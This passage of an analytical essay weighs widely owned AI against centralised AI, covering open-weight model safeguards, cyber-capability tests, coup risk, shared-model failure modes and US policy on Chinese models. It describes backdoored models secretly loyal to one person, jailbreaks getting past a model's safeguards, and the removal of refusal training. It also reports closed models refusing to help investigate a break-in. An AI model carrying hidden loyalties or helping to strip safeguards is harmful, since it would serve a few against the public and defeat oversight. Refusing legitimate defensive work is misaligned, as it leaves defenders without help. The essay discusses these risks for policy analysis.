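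That neutrality is now in doubt. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to every model developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia keeps that promise, users may notice little difference. But the leading maker of AI chips would own the main site for open models and employ the people who maintain the main program for running them at home.

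This dependence is much weaker than dependence on a closed model. The llama.cpp program supports 17 kinds of hardware, and its licence lets anyone copy it and continue developing it. If Nvidia made the project worse, people could keep using the version they had with the models they had already downloaded, an option Anthropic's customers did not have on 12 June. The study's counts of who did the work do not prove that anyone has used their position to exclude a rival. Its findings matter most for the future, because owners depend on others to support new models and chips.

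### Whether local knowledge still matters

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that economic decisions had to stay in many hands because much of the knowledge they require is local. A shopkeeper knows what regular customers like, and a haulier knows which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all this in time.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this protection. It can turn know-how into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more data at once. Their model compares a chain of cafés in which headquarters owns the premises with one in which each manager does. As long as only the managers can hold the local knowledge, it is better for them to own the cafés, because they then have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood wants. Once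 headquarters can acquire the knowledge too, central ownership is more efficient if:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés (N = 100). Coordination by headquarters makes an extra unit of a manager's effort λ times as valuable, and the manager could obtain a fraction α = 0.2 of that effort's value without headquarters. If headquarters can handle information from only 20 cafés (K = 20), λ has to exceed about 6 to favour central ownership. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.2, so a modest gain from coordination would be enough.

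Retail chains used computers to centralize decisions long before today's AI. In the 1980s, headquarters software at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which kinds to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Personal computers became common in those thirty years, yet small shops lost market share to large chains, much as Winner would have expected. Computers were not the only reason, since chains can also negotiate lower prices from suppliers.

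Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also carry knowledge the other way, from headquarters to local managers. A café owner with a good model could forecast demand, compare suppliers and check a lease without joining a chain. People on the spot also keep an advantage in rare situations that leave little data, and the law may require a human decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but that prediction is theoretical, and their evidence comes from older information technology.

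Owning the model could help the café owner keep some of this advantage. An owner who enters recipes, prices and sales into a rented service stores them on another company's computers and has to trust a contract to keep that company from exploiting them. A local model keeps the information in the café, but it does not stop a large chain from learning about the neighbourhood through its own shops.

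### If rulers no longer need people

The most serious fear is that AI could let a small group take control of a country, a danger Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. They can refuse, and coups have failed because too many did. If AI systems and robots could replace these people, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company could seize power with very little help.

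AI could concentrate power in several ways. Leaders could staff an army or ministry with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to secretly serve one person, even when other organisations used it. A small group could also keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might resist. Today's AI and robots cannot replace an army, so this is a forecast about much more capable systems.

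Personal AI would not give people back their power to refuse. Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part only if the plotters need them. If machines can do their work, owning an excellent model does not make a citizen any more necessary to the new rulers. Wide ownership would not prevent secret loyalties in models either, because personal models come from a few developers and every copy of a compromised model would contain the same flaw. Outsiders can examine open weights, which improves the chance that someone will find a hidden loyalty, but they cannot yet prove that a model has none.

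Wide ownership could do more to prevent a small group from having abilities nobody else has. In the earlier cost comparison, a server chip with many users produced about ten times as many tokens as a home card running eight agents. A data centre with 100,000 of those chips would produce about as much as a million home cards running the same model. Private owners could plausibly have that many cards between them.

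However, the two sides would not be equal even if they had the same amount of computation. The owners of a million cards would have to discover the plot, agree on a response and divide up the work, while the plotters could give all their machines one goal. The plotters would probably have a stronger model too, since open-weight models are several months behind the frontier. A coup can be over in days, before those models catch up. The owners would also need electricity and an internet connection, which a group that controlled the state could cut off. As in Winner's example of the Paris Commune, the side with more resources and better organisation would have the advantage.

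Personal AI would be most useful earlier, while the plotters still needed human cooperation and refusing could make a difference. It could help a soldier work out whether an order was legal, a journalist analyse leaked documents without alerting anyone, or officials organise a refusal. People could do all of this with less computation than the plotters have.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar put more weight on measures at the institutions that build and use the strongest AI. They recommend clear rules for its use, inspections for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful abilities among several independent bodies. Sharing these abilities resembles Barak's checks and balances, and would require courts, legislatures and competing developers to have substantial computing power of their own. A secret list of approved users, chosen by the executive branch alone, might protect computer networks from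 hackers, but it would undermine this sharing by letting the executive decide whether the institutions meant to restrain it could use the same AI.

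## Whether wide personal access makes AI less safe to deploy

AI that no government can switch off would help courts, newspapers and dissidents, but criminals and terrorists could use it too. The danger depends mainly on how much harm one person can do with a model and how long everyone else has to prepare before that person gets it. Most measurements concern hacking, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone.

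### What a developer controls before and after release

A company that runs its own model can change the rules for all its customers at once. For example, Anthropic said on 8 December 2026 that it would block everyone from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Companies give up most of this control when they publish a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes this loss of control. The table sets out the main differences.

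| Safeguard | Model hosted by its developer | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts as long as the model does | Survives release, but users can train the model further |
| Training the model to refuse | Works until a user finds a way round it | Users can often remove it easily |
| Monitoring requests and blocking dangerous ones | Can cover every user | Works only on services that choose to do it |
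| Banning users | Possible, though they may open new accounts | Works only on services that choose to do it |
| Repairing a weak safeguard | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who install the new version |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible once people have copies |

Hosting a model allows for safeguards but doesn't ensure good ones. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never got past those on Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so the comparison deserves some caution. But AISI later got a similar result with another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it used through an online service. The model refused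 none of AISI's hacking tasks, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove.

Choosing training data carefully is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is released. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with about 7 billion weights. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after the team trained them on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could use dangerous information that someone included with a question.

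Moonshot similarly cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In AISI's tests, the model still hacked about as well as the best closed model of June 2026. It might have done better without the cut, but it could still break into a small company's simulated network. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill.

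### One dangerous person among millions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are useful inventions, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making an atomic bomb had required only common materials instead of rare uranium or plutonium. Millions of people could have destroyed a city, and some would have done it.

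He hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce something like this, and that it will devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, that no authority can make all governments cooperate, and that people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

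A simple calculation shows why a few would be enough. Suppose each owner of a technology has the same small probability p of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. Among N owners:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one successful attack is 0.01 per cent with a hundred owners, 63 per cent with a million and over 99.99 per cent with ten million. A safeguard that stopped nine out of ten attackers would lower the chance with ten million owners only to 63 per cent. If a single success is catastrophic, an imperfect safeguard is little help once millions of people have the technology.

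Bostrom considers what it would take to prevent this. One possibility is surveillance thorough enough for the authorities to stop anyone who started to build the weapon. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings. He acknowledges that a despot could abuse such a system, and he does not claim that the hypothesis is true.

Much of the criticism concerns this remedy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power and might not work. A state able to watch everyone would also be very hard to remove, so surveillance meant to prevent one kind of catastrophe could cause another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's fear of an AI-enabled coup applies directly to a world where only a few approved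 groups have the strongest models.

A second objection is that defenders can lower p, because it includes the chance that an attack succeeds. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them, whereas an atomic bomb does nothing to protect a city from other atomic bombs. The size of the harm matters too. If one criminal in ten million uses AI to lock up a company's files, the crime is serious, but civilisation survives it and other companies can learn from it.

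The argument is therefore strongest for a technology that can kill millions of people in one use, before anyone can respond. Nobody has shown that a published AI model can do this. An attacker with instructions for making a weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But the argument only requires that some future model will be that dangerous, and nobody could recall its weights once they were published.

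### How far open models are behind at hacking

AISI's July 2026 study measured the lag in two ways. One used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the eight hardest usually require at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

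The study also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. From the two results, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

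Later in July, AISI tested Kimi K3 together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

The gap was wider on a test in which models try to turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* notes that the testers had disabled the American models' safeguards. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, and an ordinary customer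 would get less help from the American ones than the testers did.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a somewhat longer lag, using an index that combines many security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Most of the difference from AISI's estimate is because Epoch AI counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August, which would give four or five months.

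AISI's most recent comparison, in December, used three harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Kimi completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network without a password, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026).

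These figures support the conclusion that the two models are roughly equal on this kind of task. They don't show that Kimi is better, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
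| AISI, The Last Ones, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, security index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

The last figure measures the time until Kimi's launch in October. Its weights came out in November, so anyone who wanted their own copy had to wait nearly five months.

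Even if open-weight models stay the same length of time behind the leading models, the danger grows because the abilities they gain keep growing. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have similar abilities in 2027.

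All the ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network in one important way, because no security staff are trying to stop the model. The model also isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The results show that open-weight models can break into weakly defended networks by themselves, but not how often they would succeed against an organisation that was watching for attacks.

Models at this level are too large to run in almost any home, but that gives little protection because people can use them online. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in fees to an online service. A service can watch for hackers and ban them, but someone who rents a whole server and installs the weights avoids most of these controls. Models that fit on a laptop are about a year behind the frontier in general ability, so for now the greater hacking risk comes from large open-weight models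 on rented machines. A rule limiting what people may run at home would not address that risk.

### Biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, in biology, models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. These skills are useful to anyone doing biology, including someone trying to make a weapon. But giving expert-level answers is different from carrying out an experiment, and researchers cannot safely let a model carry out a biological attack from beginning to end, as they can let one attack a simulated network.

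The lag in hacking cannot be used to estimate a lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. OpenAI made a more direct comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in dangerous areas of biology. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and only slightly better than the open-weight models available at the time. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, and much stronger open-weight models have come out since.

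### What defenders can do in a few months

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that keeping a dangerous ability from spreading is usually the wrong goal, because falling costs will eventually put it within many people's reach. But governments and companies can prepare during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period after the first few companies have the ability and before everyone else does.

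Project Glasswing gave approved defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about four months before GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks, became available to anyone.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed a fix. Publishing the fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update. GLM-5.3 used those changes to build working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A user who merely loaded a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords.

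The model therefore needed only the time between when a repair was published and when it reached users. Shortening that time might protect Firefox users more than keeping open models another month behind closed ones.

October 2026 tested defenders on a much larger scale. PHP, a programming language, runs on an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without a password. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models. The flaws had been there for years, and OpenAI says AI found them before attackers did.

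The researchers and the PHP team had planned to disclose the flaws and the fixes together, but details leaked early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October. The PHP team released its fixes on 21 October, and attackers soon began trying large numbers of servers. Many servers were running old versions of PHP, and their owners had more work to do to protect them.

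Some website operators took precautions before they were attacked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily restricted access to their sites. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that an offline site had not necessarily been hacked.

In the first few days, the attackers achieved less than many people had feared. By 26 October they had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The final damage could be greater, because attackers who break in quietly may go unnoticed for months.

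PHP2Shell partly supports Toner's argument. Defenders with strong models found the flaws first and had repairs ready within days of the first known attack. But they lost their head start because people leaked information, and this would have happened however far behind open-weight models were. A lag of several months helps only if defenders can keep the flaws secret while they prepare, and if millions of server owners install the repair once it is released.

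A few months would be far too short for some other defences. A software company can release a fix overnight, but building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years. Toner's approach therefore requires governments to begin such work before a model reaches the dangerous level.

### When everyone uses the same model

Keeping AI in a few systems creates risks of its own. Ahn gives the example of investment firms that all use the same central model to choose trades. If the model has a blind spot, they all make the same mistake at once, and the losses could spread through the market. He expects models that people adapt on their own machines to differ more, so fewer would fail in the same way.

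Suppose each of 100 firms uses a model with a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake on a given day. If they all use the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that all 100 fail together. If their models fail independently, the average number of failures is still one per day, but the chance that ten or more firms fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. Using different models therefore makes a collapse of the whole system much less likely, although it does not make the average firm safer.

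Actual models are less independent than this, because developers train them on much of the same text, and some train their models on answers from a rival's model. A million phones running identical copies of one open-weight model would also share every flaw in it, just as a large share of the world's websites shared the flaws in PHP. Ahn's argument is therefore a stronger case for having many different models than for running them at home. Hosted models are also easier to fix, because the developer can correct a flaw for everybody, while some owners of downloaded copies will never install the new version.

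Outsiders also have more trouble finding flaws in a closed model. They can send it questions and study the answers, but only the developer and people it gives access to can examine the weights. AISI says open weights make some kinds of safety research possible, including some of its own.

Restrictions can also leave defenders without tools. When Hugging Face tried to investigate its break-in, closed models refused to help. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to break encryption will also stop researchers who want to find weak codes before criminals do. Approving trusted defenders partly solves this, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is less likely to be approved than a large technology company.

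Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that keeping AI in few hands is a brittle policy. If it fails once, through a theft, a leak or a foreign company's decision to publish its weights, a society that relied on it has no other protection. The policy also reduces competition and makes everyone depend on the same few models. They would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

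Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in safeguards inside the model, and they use the example of a fraudulent e-mail to explain why. A message asking an employee to pay an invoice may be honest or criminal, and the model that drafts it usually lacks the information to distinguish the two. The recipient's e-mail system can check where the message came from, and the company can require a second person to approve the payment. These defences work whether the sender used a closed model, an open-weight one or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect better tools for finding software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, because developers can use them before releasing a program.

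The Firefox experiment weakens that last argument a little. Firefox's developers had already repaired the flaws, but the model could still attack users who were waiting for the update. Resilience is a good answer to many limited harms, such as fraud and most hacking, but a weaker one to Bostrom's worst case, since a society may not recover from a sufficiently deadly pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about brittleness still applies there, though, because a rule in one country can't stop a developer in another from publishing weights.

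### The American debate over Chinese models

That problem became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Within days, parts of the Trump administration revived earlier efforts to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the United States, citing security. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) notes that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce once people could download the weights. Critics also said a ban would hold back innovation and encourage monopolies.

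Officials considered less drastic measures, such as stopping government agencies from buying products that use Chinese models or issuing security warnings to discourage companies. According to ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had already explored in 2025 whether to add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. That would have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models.

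Some supporters of restrictions worry about what hackers can do with the models, while others fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, says that risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. He and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

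Companies reply that the models are cheap and good enough, and say they can use them safely. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs a limited number of Chinese models, only through approved American providers, and keeps its data separate. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, said it had substantially retrained its copy of Alibaba's Qwen and ran it on its own systems. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

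These precautions keep a company's data away from China, but they do not rule out a flaw or bias in the weights. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress.

By October the government had put none of the laboratories on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical measures against distillation and support for American open-weight models. American companies already publish such models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron.

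In November, Treasury and White House officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The officials wanted to discourage companies from using the models, but without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers, but it would not stop criminals from using the models, because they would not comply. As of 20 November, the government had neither restricted the models nor punished their developers, and it was unclear whether the disclosure plan was gaining support.
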